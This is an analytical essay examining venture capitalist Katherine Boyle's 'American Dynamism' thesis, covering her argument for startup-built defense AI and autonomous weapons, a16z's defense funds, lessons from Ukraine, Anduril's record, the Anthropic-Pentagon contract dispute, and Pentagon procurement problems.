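# Katherine Boyle's American Dynamism: the case for defense AI and against restrictive regulation

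## Who Katherine Boyle is and what American Dynamism claims

Katherine Boyle is a former newspaper reporter and an American venture capitalist, an investor who buys shares in young companies in the hope that a few of them grow very large. She is a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley investment firm, where she co-founded the team that backs companies in defense, aerospace, manufacturing, public safety and similar fields. "American Dynamism" is her name for startups that serve the national interest, and for the belief that they can reverse national stagnation. Building on that belief, she argues publicly that AI and autonomous weapons deter war, that the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025) must change how it buys, and that restrictive rules on AI would help China.

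### From the Post to a16z

Boyle studied government at Georgetown and public advocacy in Galway, Ireland, then covered culture for The Washington Post in the early 2010s. She recalled in a 2022 interview that every story she worked on had something to do with technology reaching an old institution, though she did not write about technology itself. In 2014 she left for an MBA at Stanford. While there she cold-emailed the investor Peter Thiel, which led to a summer internship working on defense startups at the venture firm Founders Fund. General Catalyst, another venture firm, hired her in 2016. She pressed it to invest early in the weapons maker Anduril, became a partner in 2020, and the next year took charge of its new "civic technology" business, which covered startups in fields such as defense, infrastructure and education. She moved to a16z at the end of 2021.

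According to *Katherine Boyle*, her profile on a16z's website, she is a director of Apex Space, which builds satellites; Northwood Space, which builds satellite ground stations; and Hadrian, which runs automated factories for aerospace and defense parts. She is a board observer at Saronic, which makes autonomous boats, and Castelion, which makes missiles. She also sits on the boards of FedEx and the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. Some other profiles also put her on Anduril's board, but a16z calls her an early investor in the company and lists no board seat there.

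These positions give Boyle a direct stake in her argument that government should rely more on startups, because several of her own companies need the government as a customer. Her evidence therefore deserves close scrutiny, though her stake is no reason to think she is wrong.

### The argument of the 2022 essay

Boyle (2022), in *Building American Dynamism*, starts from someone else's diagnosis. The columnist Ross Douthat published *The Decadent Society* just before the pandemic and named four signs of decline: failing institutions, a stagnant economy and stagnant technology, falling birth rates, and a derivative culture. Boyle thinks Douthat and the other "stagnationists" were right about institutions and badly wrong about technology. (She says little in the essay about the other two signs, though the family became the subject of a speech she gave in 2025.)

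Her main evidence about institutions is the withdrawal from Afghanistan, which followed what she puts at $2 trillion of spending. She notes that before the withdrawal, 69 percent of Americans had "quite a lot of confidence" in the military, the most trusted part of government. She thinks the withdrawal damaged even that confidence, and that public schools and the medical establishment lost a great deal of trust during the pandemic.

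She contrasts this with the technology industry, which she calls the only sector of the economy to have kept its dynamism over 25 years. She writes that the six most valuable American companies in 2022 were all technology companies, while none of the top six in 1996 were. During the pandemic Moderna produced a vaccine while Amazon, Zoom and Netflix kept running, and in her view these companies made up for what government failed to do.

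From these two premises, she concludes that the "only way" to reverse stagnation is for technologists to build companies that support the national interest, in areas from national security and public safety to housing and education. In her view, government is the last sector that software has yet to transform, held back by special interests, bad incentives and regulatory capture (the tendency of regulators to serve the industries they oversee). She asks why software can't fix government if it has kept every other industry from stagnating.

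One answer is that the other industries had an easier job. A high share price shows that investors expect profits from customers who choose to buy. Netflix can ignore people who don't want it, but a public school has to take every child in its district. Much of government's work is like this, and government does it because nobody found a way to sell it. So the technology sector's growth is decent evidence that its companies are well run, but rather weak evidence that they could run a school system or a housing program.

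Her own examples are mixed too. The Manhattan Project and the Moon landing, which she names as examples of America at its most dynamic, were both government programs. Moderna developed its vaccine with scientists from the National Institutes of Health and a large amount of federal money. Ryan Petersen, founder of the freight company Flexport, toured the congested Port of Long Beach by boat in late 2021 and tweeted his remedies. Boyle credits him with helping the public understand the crisis, which seems fair, but she gives no figure for how far the backlog shrank as a result. These cases support the claim that private companies can do important public work, often with public money, but they fall far short of showing that "only" private companies can do it.

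### Why now

Boyle gives three reasons for thinking that startups can take on national problems now when they could not before.

The first is private capital. Boyle argues that venture investors are better than agencies at taking risks, allocating money and checking what became of it, because their pay depends on the result. She also describes a "global capital glut" that would let investors sustain companies with expensive things to build. That description soon became outdated, as American venture firms raised nearly $223 billion for new funds in 2022, the peak year, but $66.1 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026). A company that needs a factory and ten years to develop can't count on a glut lasting that long.

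Her second reason is talent. Government has struggled to attract able people since the 1970s, she writes, and was already describing this as a "quiet crisis" in its own studies thirty years ago. Young people who would once have gone into public service, think tanks or academia now join startups. She returns to this theme in *Katherine Boyle*, a podcast conversation (Boyle and LaBossiere, 2025), where she discusses how public service became uncool. The talent shortage is also her best reply to the point about the Moon landing, since she can say that the government that managed it no longer has the people. But the shortage is equally an argument for paying civil servants more and hiring them faster. If the missing people went to startups, encouraging more startups may deepen the shortage, and an agency that has lost its engineers will find it harder to judge what the startups are selling.

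Boyle's third reason is that the government is changing as a customer, "albeit reluctantly". Procurement officers use modern software at home and 20-year-old software at work. She says the Pentagon realized in the early 2010s that it might not keep up with adversaries without ties to the technology industry, and she expects other departments to follow. Her thesis depends on this reason more than she acknowledges. In these industries, she observes, the government is a customer, a competitor, or both. Where it is the only large customer, a company with private capital and talented staff can build a good product and still go bankrupt waiting for an order.

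### One trillion dollars against six

The essay's main statistic supports the first reason. Over two decades, Boyle writes, American startups received roughly $1 trillion of venture money, while the country spent $6 trillion on the War on Terror, including its failed attempt to rebuild Afghanistan. She concludes: "The outcomes are different due to incentives, not investment."

The comparison doesn't hold up because the two sums measure different things. The $1 trillion is capital that investors used to buy shares, and they can judge the outcome by what those shares are now worth. The $6 trillion was spent on a war, on things like salaries, fuel and ammunition, and its purpose was security, which has no market price. Even someone who believes the war was a disaster, as Boyle clearly does, has no way to put the two results on a common scale.

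A venture investor can also choose which problems to take on, abandon the ones that go badly, and do well if a handful of companies succeed and most fail. An army can't occupy many countries and accept failure in most of them. A large share of the war money went to private contractors, who had a profit motive too. If incentives alone explained the difference, those contractors should have done better.

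Testing Boyle's claim about incentives would require comparing a venture-backed supplier with an established contractor building the same thing, on price, time and performance. Her closest example is rocketry, where private companies reached milestones that only states had reached before and the cost of a launch fell. This is a much better argument than the one about trillions. But it covers only one industry, and the leading startup in that industry, SpaceX, built its reputation partly on NASA-funded work carrying cargo and astronauts to the International Space Station.

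### What the essay excludes and what it omits

Boyle sharply distinguishes American Dynamism from both "govtech" and ESG. By govtech she means companies that sell software to make bureaucratic operations slightly more efficient. ESG (environmental, social and governance) is a set of standards for judging companies on more than profit, and she dismisses it as a term made by and for bureaucrats. She objects that in both cases founders who want to do good end up with small results, and she wants companies that tackle the problem directly.

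The distinction is hard to maintain in practice. One of the companies she praises in the same essay is Mark43, which sells records and dispatch software to police departments. When a16z drew up its first list of American Dynamism companies later that year, one of the two entries in its GovTech category was OpenGov, which sells budgeting software to cities and states.

Boyle closes by discussing the national mood. In a Pew poll, 68 percent of Americans said their children would not be better off than they were, and Boyle thinks technology can restore their faith. She says dynamism is "also a feeling", one of growth and momentum. This works well enough as a rallying cry, but it makes her thesis difficult to refute, because she sets no measure or date for judging whether startups have failed to bring about renewal.

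Unlike Boyle's later statements, the essay never mentions artificial intelligence by name, though it discusses software throughout. It mentions China once, as an example of a country where public service in the technology sector is effectively mandatory. By contrast, the practice's current page, a16z's *America is Building again*, describes strategic competition with China across AI, semiconductors, rare earth minerals, shipbuilding and space. The case for military AI and against restrictive regulation is therefore an addition to the 2022 thesis and needs its own evidence.

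### How the thesis became a fund

Boyle published her essay on January 14, 2022, just under six weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In a 2023 speech that a16z published, she recalled that the essay had seemed "somewhat controversial, maybe even a little shocking" to her friends in San Francisco. In its summary of an interview with her, a16z (2026) similarly describes Silicon Valley as "stunned" to hear anyone say "America" out loud.

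Boyle's thesis gave a name and a justification to bets that a16z had already begun to make. *Investing in American Dynamism* (Ulevitch and Boyle, 2022), the post that launched the investment practice on the same day, cited existing holdings in Anduril, the license-plate camera company Flock Safety, Samsara, Shield AI and Skydio. David Ulevitch was the other general partner behind the launch. The climate-technology investor and podcast producer MCJ, in *The Rise of American Dynamism with a16z*, says the idea emerged from patterns in the firm's portfolio. Noahpinion's *Interview* traces it to "It's Time to Build", an April 2020 essay by the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen.

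The practice set out to fund companies in aerospace, defense, education, housing, transportation, public safety, supply chains, industrials and manufacturing. In a separate announcement carried by the security newsletter OODA Loop, a16z committed $500 million to such companies and promised further support from its $5 billion growth fund. A dedicated fund of $600 million followed in April 2024, which *From Thesis to Meme to Fund* (Ulevitch and Boyle, 2025) presents as the last stage of the idea's progress. In January 2026, *Why Are We Here?* (Horowitz, 2026) announced a second fund of $1.176 billion.

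That is nearly double, but the whole firm was growing at about the same rate. The 2024 fund was part of a $7.2 billion raise, according to *Andreessen Horowitz Raises More Than $15 Billion in New Funds* (2026) by Cooley, the law firm that advised on both rounds. The 2026 fund was part of a raise of just over $15 billion. American Dynamism made up about 8 percent each time. The reporter for Fortune (2026) had expected more, given how popular defense investing had become. The fund's size probably understates the firm's exposure to these companies, since the new $6.75 billion growth fund can also invest in them once they are larger. In August 2026 the firm raised another $1.1 billion for AI hardware, and that fund too covers robotics, according to Stanciuc's *a16z has raised $1.1bn to invest in the physical layer of AI* (2026).

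The firm also publishes lists of fifty companies that it thinks embody the idea. The first, a16z's *The American Dynamism 50*, came out in late 2022 and was limited to private, venture-funded companies based in the United States. It left out biology and health companies, which other a16z teams handle. The firm weighed mission, momentum, past funding and estimated job creation, and asked a panel of 30 outside leaders from government and business to comment on the finalists. Only six of the fifty fell under "Defense & Public Safety". The rest included an app for people on food stamps, software for foster-care agencies, a maker of factory-built homes and several nuclear energy startups.

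Later lists had narrower themes. The AI edition of a16z's *The American Dynamism 50* included only companies that use AI, and the firm acknowledged that this excluded many "hugely consequential" ones. It came out in January 2024, according to a post that KoBold Metals reproduced. The list still included Databricks, a data company whose customers include Adobe and Comcast, and a firm that makes robots to assemble ready meals. The 2025 list focused on the Indo-Pacific, where the United States and China face each other militarily.

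The lists are weak evidence for the thesis because a16z requires momentum and past funding for inclusion. They therefore leave out companies that tried to fix a national problem and collapsed, as well as public agencies that fixed one by themselves. The lists do give some support to the point about talent. The first has a section on thirteen founders with government experience, including a former Navy SEAL and a former counterterrorism analyst. Others had held briefer or advisory posts, such as a White House fellowship.

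### Newspapers and the work of government

Boyle views the press much as she views government, though on a smaller scale. In the 2022 essay, she uses newspapers to show what happens to an institution that people distrust. She warns that schools and the medical establishment "could go the way of mainstream newspapers", with only a fraction of the country caring what they have to say. She gives a figure for the military but none for this claim, and seems to assume that her readers already agree.

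Her remedy here is also to back a new entrant. According to a16z, she champions independent media, and she served on the board of The Free Press, the news and opinion company founded by the journalist Bari Weiss, until its sale to Paramount Skydance in 2025. The sale suggests that a startup could win readers and a buyer in a field Boyle regards as exhausted. It also made The Free Press part of a large media conglomerate that owns CBS News, so the company is no longer independent in the ordinary sense. It is too early to tell whether The Free Press will change its new owner or be changed by it.

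Boyle made an early version of her argument about government in 2018, when, by her own account, she wrote in The Washington Post that startups had begun "usurping the responsibilities of governments at breathtaking pace". She cites Uber and Lyft supplementing public transport and the software company Palantir assisting the intelligence agencies. Marietje Schaake, a policy fellow at Stanford, has described much the same development with alarm. According to Stanford HAI's *The Tech Coup* (2024), a summary of Schaake's book of the same name, technology companies are taking on roles normally kept for governments, and their unchecked power threatens the democratic rule of law.

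So Boyle and Schaake largely agree about what is happening, but they disagree about what makes it acceptable for someone to do the state's work. Boyle's criterion is performance. She argues that government cannot meet its citizens' needs without the industry's help, and that professional investors will notice failure sooner than bureaucrats do. But investors look for failure to make money, and a firm can be very profitable while serving the public badly. Voters can at least remove a government, but they cannot remove a company's board. Boyle's essay has no answer to this problem, which gets harder when the work is policing or war.

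## The case for building AI weapons and working with the military

Boyle's main worry about war is that the best American engineers will stay away from it. She makes her case for working with the military in several talks and interviews, and it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Russia and China will build advanced weapons whatever American engineers decide.
2. Superior American weapons deter war.
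3. If war comes anyway, precise weapons make it shorter and spare civilians.
4. So engineers who refuse to work with the military leave the country weaker.

Boyle made most of this case on stage in October 2024. Mathews (2024) quotes her in *Andreessen Horowitz defense tech investor Katherine Boyle says 'Ukraine changed everything'* as saying that Russia and China, as dictatorships, "have no problem" making their best people work on weapons. She says America has to persuade its own, and if it fails, "we are going to lose the battle of the future."

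Russia and China are arming, but it is less clear that they would do so regardless of what America does. Boyle mentioned on the same stage that one company says Xi Jinping is setting its product strategy. If American companies plan around China, Chinese planners presumably watch American companies too, so each side's weapons are part of the reason for the other's. The United States and the Soviet Union were in that position and still signed treaties limiting their missiles. AI would be harder to limit because satellites can photograph missile silos but not the software that lets a drone choose its own target. That difficulty supports Boyle's premise better than her own point about dictatorships does.

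She argued for this conclusion most emotionally in *How to Win the Fight for America*, a November 2023 speech that The Free Press published. She repeats the phrase "You win a war against America when..." and follows it mostly with cultural problems: fear of technology, suspicion of builders, fading patriotism and faith, crime, and TikTok. She discusses weapons only near the end, where she says that America knows how to build missiles and drone swarms, and that if it loses, it will be "because we doubt the beauty and nobility of what we're building."

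This speech is about morale, and it would be unfair to judge it as a policy paper, but it leaves little room for reasonable objectors. In Boyle's account, an engineer who thinks a particular weapon will misfire and one who has lost faith in the country both count as doubters, even though only the first is objecting to the weapon itself.

### Does military superiority prevent war?

Deterrence is meant to convince an opponent that attacking would do it more harm than good. A country can threaten to retaliate, or it can make the attack likely to fail. Boyle doesn't separate the two. Cheap drone boats around Taiwan would mostly do the second, since they could sink an invasion fleet, while hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, could do either. In her February 2026 conversation at a Wall Street Journal event, which a16z released as a podcast, she recalled the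 founders of the missile maker Castelion pitching it as "a deterrence company".

Either way, the opponent has to know about the weapon, believe that it works and expect America to use it. It is hard to show an enemy how good software is without also showing how to beat it. The opponent also has to resist the temptation to strike first, before the gap widens. When Andy Serwer of Barron's interviewed Boyle, he asked her directly whether escalation was an issue. She said that a war in space would be very different, and then talked about how a defense industry decays in peacetime. Her concern about decay is reasonable, but it doesn't answer his question.

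Scholars have argued over the historical evidence for decades. In 1984 the political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett examined 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one state tried to protect another from attack. They found that local military strength and close economic and political ties between the two states helped, while nuclear weapons made only a marginal difference. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein later reexamined the same cases and rejected most of them as misclassified.

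Deterrence is hard to prove because nobody can observe a war that didn't happen. Boyle's case would gain most from evidence of an adversary's reasoning, such as records showing that Chinese leaders delayed a move against Taiwan because of particular American weapons. Several more years without an invasion would prove little, since Beijing could have other reasons to wait.

Superior weapons can also make war more attractive to whoever has them. Boyle interviewed Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, at a16z's Washington summit in early March 2026, and opened with the news that the United States and Israel had just bombed Iran and that the Middle East was at war. In the recording, The a16z Show's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp on the Zero-Sum AI Race* (2026), Karp says that America has re-established deterrence within the past year. He cites its operations in Iran and Venezuela, but America was the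 attacker in both. These operations may have frightened other governments, as he believes, but they are odd evidence that better weapons prevent war.

William Hartung and Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, criticize this whole outlook in *The Trillion Dollar War Machine* (2025). They describe the new weapons companies as the latest addition to a lobby that profits from high military spending, and they warn of militarism without adequate safeguards on AI. The profit motive is a good reason to distrust a weapons investor's forecast of the threat, but it doesn't show that the weapons fail to deter, since a company is paid the same for missiles that are never fired.

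### Precision

When a 2024 discussion turned to ethics, Boyle replied that new technologies let the military do less harm to civilians. If a war does come, she said, these technologies help it happen "as quickly as possible or in as precise a way as possible."

Boyle is right that individual weapons have become more precise. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found that only about a fifth of the bombs American crews aimed at precision targets in Europe during the Second World War landed within 1,000 feet of the target. A modern guided bomb usually lands within a few yards.

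A precise weapon can still kill civilians if the intelligence behind the strike is wrong. In 2021 The New York Times published the Pentagon's assessments of civilian deaths from airstrikes in Iraq and Syria. In many of those cases, the bomb hit where the crew aimed it, but the intelligence was wrong. Autonomous weapons use software to make some of the judgments about whom to target. Boyle's claim therefore depends on whether the software can distinguish fighters from civilians better than a tired analyst can, in places and weather where its developers never tested it.

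Total civilian deaths also depend on the number of strikes. If each strike kills half as many civilians, but commanders order three times as many strikes because each one seems inexpensive and unlikely to harm civilians, total deaths rise by 50 percent.

Boyle's own description of Ukraine is evidence against her claim that precise weapons make wars shorter. Both armies there have enormous numbers of accurate drones, yet in February 2026, nearly four years into the war, she said that it looked like 1914 on the ground. Precision probably does shorten a war when only one side has it, but when both do, moving in the open becomes so dangerous that soldiers dig in.

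### Google and Project Maven

The standard example of engineers refusing military work is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to use AI to identify objects in drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. Google supplied some of the software. In spring 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would let the contract lapse and published AI principles that ruled out weapons, a pledge it dropped in February 2025.

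In a16z's *David Ulevitch, Katherine Boyle, Ben & Marc*, a conversation about why Silicon Valley turned against defense, Ben Horowitz calls Maven a watershed. He finds it strange to claim the moral high ground while denying good equipment to soldiers who risk their lives. Boyle talks about culture instead. In Washington she saw people in uniform on the metro every day, while in Silicon Valley a person could go a decade without seeing anyone in uniform. She also thinks the film *The Social Network* drew a generation of students toward apps and away from physical engineering.

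She is more direct about Maven in Aleph's podcast interview *Andreessen GP Katherine Boyle on the Battle for America’s Future* (2025), where she says that Google employees "stormed out" in 2017 and that this was "the impetus for Anduril". In 2026 she again described a walkout and dated it to 2017.

This gets the order of events wrong. Anduril's founders started the company in 2017, months before the protest at Google, so the protest can't be why Anduril exists, though it may well have helped the company recruit engineers and raise money. Google employees did stage a mass walkout in November 2018, but over Google's handling of sexual harassment.

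Maven's later history matters more for Boyle's argument. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir, and at the 2026 summit Karp credited Maven with letting America target in a way no other country can. So the industry's most famous refusal seems to have done the military little lasting harm. This is awkward for Boyle's conclusion, and just as awkward for the protesters, who failed to stop the project.

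Boyle could fairly reply that Maven survived only because other companies said yes, and that she is warning about what would happen if they all said no. But by her own account, a general boycott is now unlikely. She said in 2026 that every venture firm in Silicon Valley was investing in these fields. She even told Aleph that "forgiveness is probably a good thing" if Google now wants defense work.

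### What Boyle takes from Ukraine

Boyle thinks the main lesson of Ukraine is about cost. The Pentagon has long bought what it calls exquisite systems, which are expensive, few in number and slow to build. She wants it to buy more "attritable" ones, meaning machines cheap enough to lose. She told a16z that if a thousand-dollar drone can destroy a system worth hundreds of millions, the economics of war have changed. At those prices, an attacker could lose 10,000 drones for every one that got through and still spend only about $10 million, far less than the system is worth.

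In the same conversation, Marc Andreessen adds that the two armies keep changing their technology and tactics, and that Ukraine would have lost long ago if it had adapted slowly. Much of this adaptation is in software, because a drone's radio link or navigation may stop working once the enemy learns to jam it, and someone then has to rewrite the code within days or weeks.

To her credit, Boyle includes some details that are less convenient for her case. On a visit to Ukraine's border in about mid-2024, she asked people involved in the operations which technology was most critical. She expected them to say drones, but they all said Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. She also points out that China has supplied drone parts to both sides, so its factories have grown with the war while American ones have not.

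These facts are hard to reconcile with her premise about superiority. If cheap drones can destroy the best equipment, they help weaker countries against stronger ones, and an American lead in technology protects the country less than it used to. The ability to make a great many drones then matters most, and Boyle thinks China is ahead in that. Her lesson from Ukraine therefore supports building factories more than it supports any particular advance in AI.

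American startups have had a mixed record in Ukraine. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2024 that most of their small drones had performed poorly there and were expensive, prone to faults and vulnerable to Russian jamming. One of the companies was Skydio, an a16z investment that Boyle cites as proof that America can make drones. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, told the newspaper that the model it had sent was not a success at the front. Shield AI, another a16z company, did better with a larger surveillance drone, the V-BAT, which kept flying despite jamming in 2024.

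Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, according to a 2023 estimate by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank. It replaced them largely with drones that its own workshops assembled, often from Chinese parts. Those workshops were close to the soldiers using the drones and could fix problems quickly, an advantage that a startup in California lacks even with venture capital and talented staff.

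### Anduril as the test case

Anduril fits Boyle's argument better than any other company. Palmer Luckey, who had sold the virtual-reality company Oculus to Facebook, founded it with a group that included several former Palantir employees. To support a $2 million seed investment in Anduril, Boyle reportedly wrote a 16-page memo on just war theory, the philosophical tradition about when war is justified and how armies may fight it.

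A weapons maker can help soldiers meet the second half of just war theory, which requires them to tell combatants from civilians and to keep harm in proportion. The first half requires that the cause be just and that war be the last resort, which depends on the government that owns the drone rather than on how good the drone is. Investors have no say in that once the company has delivered it.

Most of Anduril's machines share a software system called Lattice, which merges data from radars, cameras and drones into one picture and uses AI to detect and classify objects. An operator can then give tasks to many machines at once, and the machines work out details such as their routes. With this system, a small crew could manage the large numbers of cheap vehicles that Boyle has in mind.

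The military is buying AI weapons. In April 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to develop uncrewed jets that fly alongside piloted fighters, and Anduril's version first flew in October 2025. The Marine Corps awarded Anduril a counter-drone contract worth up to $642 million in March 2025. A year later the Army combined its purchases from the company into one agreement worth up to $20 billion, though it may spend much less.

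Anduril's products have also had problems in tests and in combat. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats running the company's Lattice software had failed during a Navy exercise off California that May. In August, a test of an Anduril drone interceptor started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. In Ukraine, according to the same report, the company's Altius attack drones crashed or missed their targets, and Ukrainian forces stopped using them in 2024.

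Anduril replied that it tests hard and expects things to break. This is a decent answer for the boats and the fire, since a company that never fails a test is probably testing too gently. It is a weaker answer for Altius, which failed in a war.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argues in *From Blitzkrieg to Blitzscaling* (2025) that venture investors need rapid growth and very large returns, and that as their influence spreads, the military starts to prize speed and scale over caution. Boyle's praise for companies that go "from 1 to 10 to 10,000 as quickly as possible" shows the same preference for speed and scale. Still, investors' hurry does damage only if the customer gives in to it, and the Pentagon can insist on testing. It would help to know whether weapons from venture-backed companies get less testing before they reach troops than those from older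 contractors, and whether they fail more often in use.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is a harder case for Boyle than Google was. It was willing to work with the military and signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

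Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the dispute through the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the term, and the company refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

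The word "lawful" restricts autonomous weapons less than it seems to, because American law has no general ban on them. A Pentagon directive calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but the Pentagon can rewrite it.

The Pentagon also has a serious argument. A commander needs to know that a tool will work during an operation, and voters never chose Amodei to decide what the military may do. Elon Musk, whom Boyle admires, raised the same problem in 2022 when he declined a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Boyle's colleague David Ulevitch sides with the government on the general principle. In Semafor's *Tech CEOs need to leave their ‘God complex’ behind*, he says he trusts elected leaders and the oversight around them, and wants the people who serve the country to have the best capabilities.

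If soldiers deserve the best technology, that is also a reason not to ban a model they were relying on. Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*, writes that the Pentagon confirmed Claude had been key to its preparations for the strike on Iran. The Pentagon chose to ban Claude despite this drawback. It could have bought Claude for everything else and used another company's model for the two disputed purposes. OpenAI signed a deal for classified work soon after the threat to Anthropic.

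Karp had a stake in the quarrel because Palantir's platform used Claude, and losing it would mean rebuilding in the middle of contracts. At the summit he warned that if AI companies take away white-collar jobs and also "screw the military", the government will nationalize them. He also told Boyle that Americans in both parties object to technology that severely weakens their privacy rights, and that clearing up cultural misunderstandings would bring the two sides close to agreement. Days later, Mathews (2026) reported in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products* that, in Karp's view, domestic surveillance had never been the plan.

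Boyle moderated the session without naming Anthropic or taking a side. She said that America's adversaries were watching "contracting wars that are playing out in press releases", and she suggested that Washington understands AI as a zero-sum contest while Silicon Valley does not. Those remarks suggest she wanted the fight to end, but either party could have ended it.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers, and the courts have split. Press Rundown reports that a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. On September 25, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, holding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national-security risk.

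Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

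If the ruling stands, it will complicate Boyle's appeal to engineers. A company that works with the military and later objects to a single use could lose the Pentagon's business and any business from other defense contractors on Pentagon projects. Founders with doubts about some military uses would then have a good reason to avoid military work altogether, since staying away carries little risk.

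## Selling to government: procurement, factories and policing

A founder with no moral doubts about military work can still go bankrupt doing it, as Boyle was warning before she launched American Dynamism. Her main complaint is that the Pentagon plans its purchases years ahead, while a startup often has cash for two years or less.

### How a startup runs out of money

To buy new equipment, the Pentagon usually begins by writing a requirement, which states what the equipment must do. One of the armed services then fits it into a five-year spending plan, the president includes it in the annual budget request, and Congress approves the money. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, objects that this process makes the military secure long-term funding before it knows what it needs.

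Congress is often late with the budget as well. It has needed a stopgap in every cycle of the past five years, according to *DoW Contracting for Startups 101*, a primer by Boyle's colleagues (McEntush, Hay and Oliver, 2026). A stopgap typically lasts two or three months, during which the Pentagon can start very little new work.

A startup can get money for a prototype through small research grants or flexible agreements outside the normal contracting rules. Selling to the military in quantity takes much longer, because that money comes from a separate procurement budget and a product usually needs its own line in it first. People in the industry call the wait between prototype funding and procurement funding the "valley of death".

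Suppose a startup makes a radar that spots small drones, and the Army is its only customer. The sums and dates are hypothetical, but the grant is within the usual range and the dates follow the normal budget calendar.

| Date | What happens | Cash left |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | The startup raises $20 million and begins spending $900,000 a month | $20 million |
| July 2027 | It wins a $1.5 million prototype grant | $16.1 million |
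| April 2028 | The radar passes its tests, two months after the 2029 budget went to Congress | $8 million |
| January 2029 | The Army has put the radar in its 2030 plan, but the startup's money runs out | None |
| October 2029 | The 2030 budget year begins with a stopgap | None |
| January 2030 | Congress passes the full budget | None |
| April 2030 | The Army is ready to sign a production contract | None |

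The company needs another $13.5 million to survive the last 15 months, and that doesn't include money for a factory. An Air Force program offers up to $15 million to bridge such gaps if someone else matches it, but the Army has no equivalent. Private investors could help. Boyle told the podcast Acquisition Talk in January 2022 that they will back a young company that has only research money, but they want to see a production contract by its next big funding round, the Series B.

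Nobody knows how many companies fail this way. GAO found that in fiscal 2024 the Pentagon committed more than $16 billion to flexible prototype agreements and $2 billion to production under similar agreements. The actual drop in spending from prototypes to production is probably smaller, because many companies switch to standard contracts for production. The Pentagon doesn't systematically track which of those contracts began as prototypes.

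### What Boyle wants changed

In December 2021, during the Reagan National Defense Forum, an annual meeting of defense officials and executives, Boyle tweeted, "Time is running out with Silicon Valley." In the same thread, she asked the Pentagon to give real production contracts to the best startups, stop punishing procurement officers who bet on them, and commit to long-term change. Acquisition Talk's *Time is running out for DoD with Silicon Valley* (2021) reproduces much of the thread.

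In the interview a month later, she said the Pentagon spreads its money too thinly and should give five companies $20 million each rather than divide $100 million among a thousand. She admitted that government dislikes picking winners, but said China always does it.

Boyle had warned that the Pentagon had about two years before founders and investors walked away. So far, she has been wrong about private money. In 2023 she called the prediction "a moot point" because Russia had invaded Ukraine. Venture investors put roughly $40 billion into defense and dual-use companies in 2025, more than double the 2024 figure, according to a commentary by a venture investor for the think tank CNAS (2026). They evidently invested ahead of government orders, and they now have far more to lose than in 2021 if those orders don't come.

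Boyle has also changed her mind about the remedy. In 2021 she wrote that the Pentagon "doesn't need acquisition reform". By September 2025, Ulevitch, Boyle and Cronin (2025), in *Why America Needs Dynamic Defense Reform*, were quoting a congressman's call to blow up the system. They asked Congress to:

- make the Pentagon look for commercial products first
- let officials move money within a group of related programs toward whatever works
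- stop favoring companies just because they have held contracts before
- free more newcomers from the rules written for traditional contractors
- reward procurement staff for taking sensible risks.

The newer position is better. In the radar example, a bold procurement officer could have shortened the last few months, but no officer can spend money that Congress hasn't approved.

The history in the 2025 essay is weaker. It blames "Soviet-style central planning", with five-year plans, and promises a return to the system behind America's technological lead in the Cold War. But the Pentagon adopted five-year planning in the early 1960s and developed stealth aircraft and GPS while using it.

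In *The American Edge* (2025), military analyst Seth Jones reads Boyle as worried about the business climate and the procurement system, since America already has plenty of advanced companies. Jones largely agrees and also wants to cut excessive regulation, but he says the country must also commit to spending on production capacity.

### Have startups won more of the money?

The Silicon Valley Defense Group publishes an annual list of 100 leading national-security companies with private backing, including 15 that a16z has funded. The 100 companies together received about 0.5 percent of the Pentagon's contract money last year, according to Axios' *Defense-tech diversifies as "voracious" investors pour in* (2026). Their contracts from all federal agencies rose 22 percent to $4.3 billion in fiscal 2025, as Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased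 In FY ‘25* (2026) reports.

The 0.5 percent figure understates what venture-backed companies have achieved, because the list drops companies that go public, such as Palantir. It is also a poor measure of how well the Pentagon buys, since much of the budget goes to things few startups sell, like submarines and the upkeep of old aircraft.

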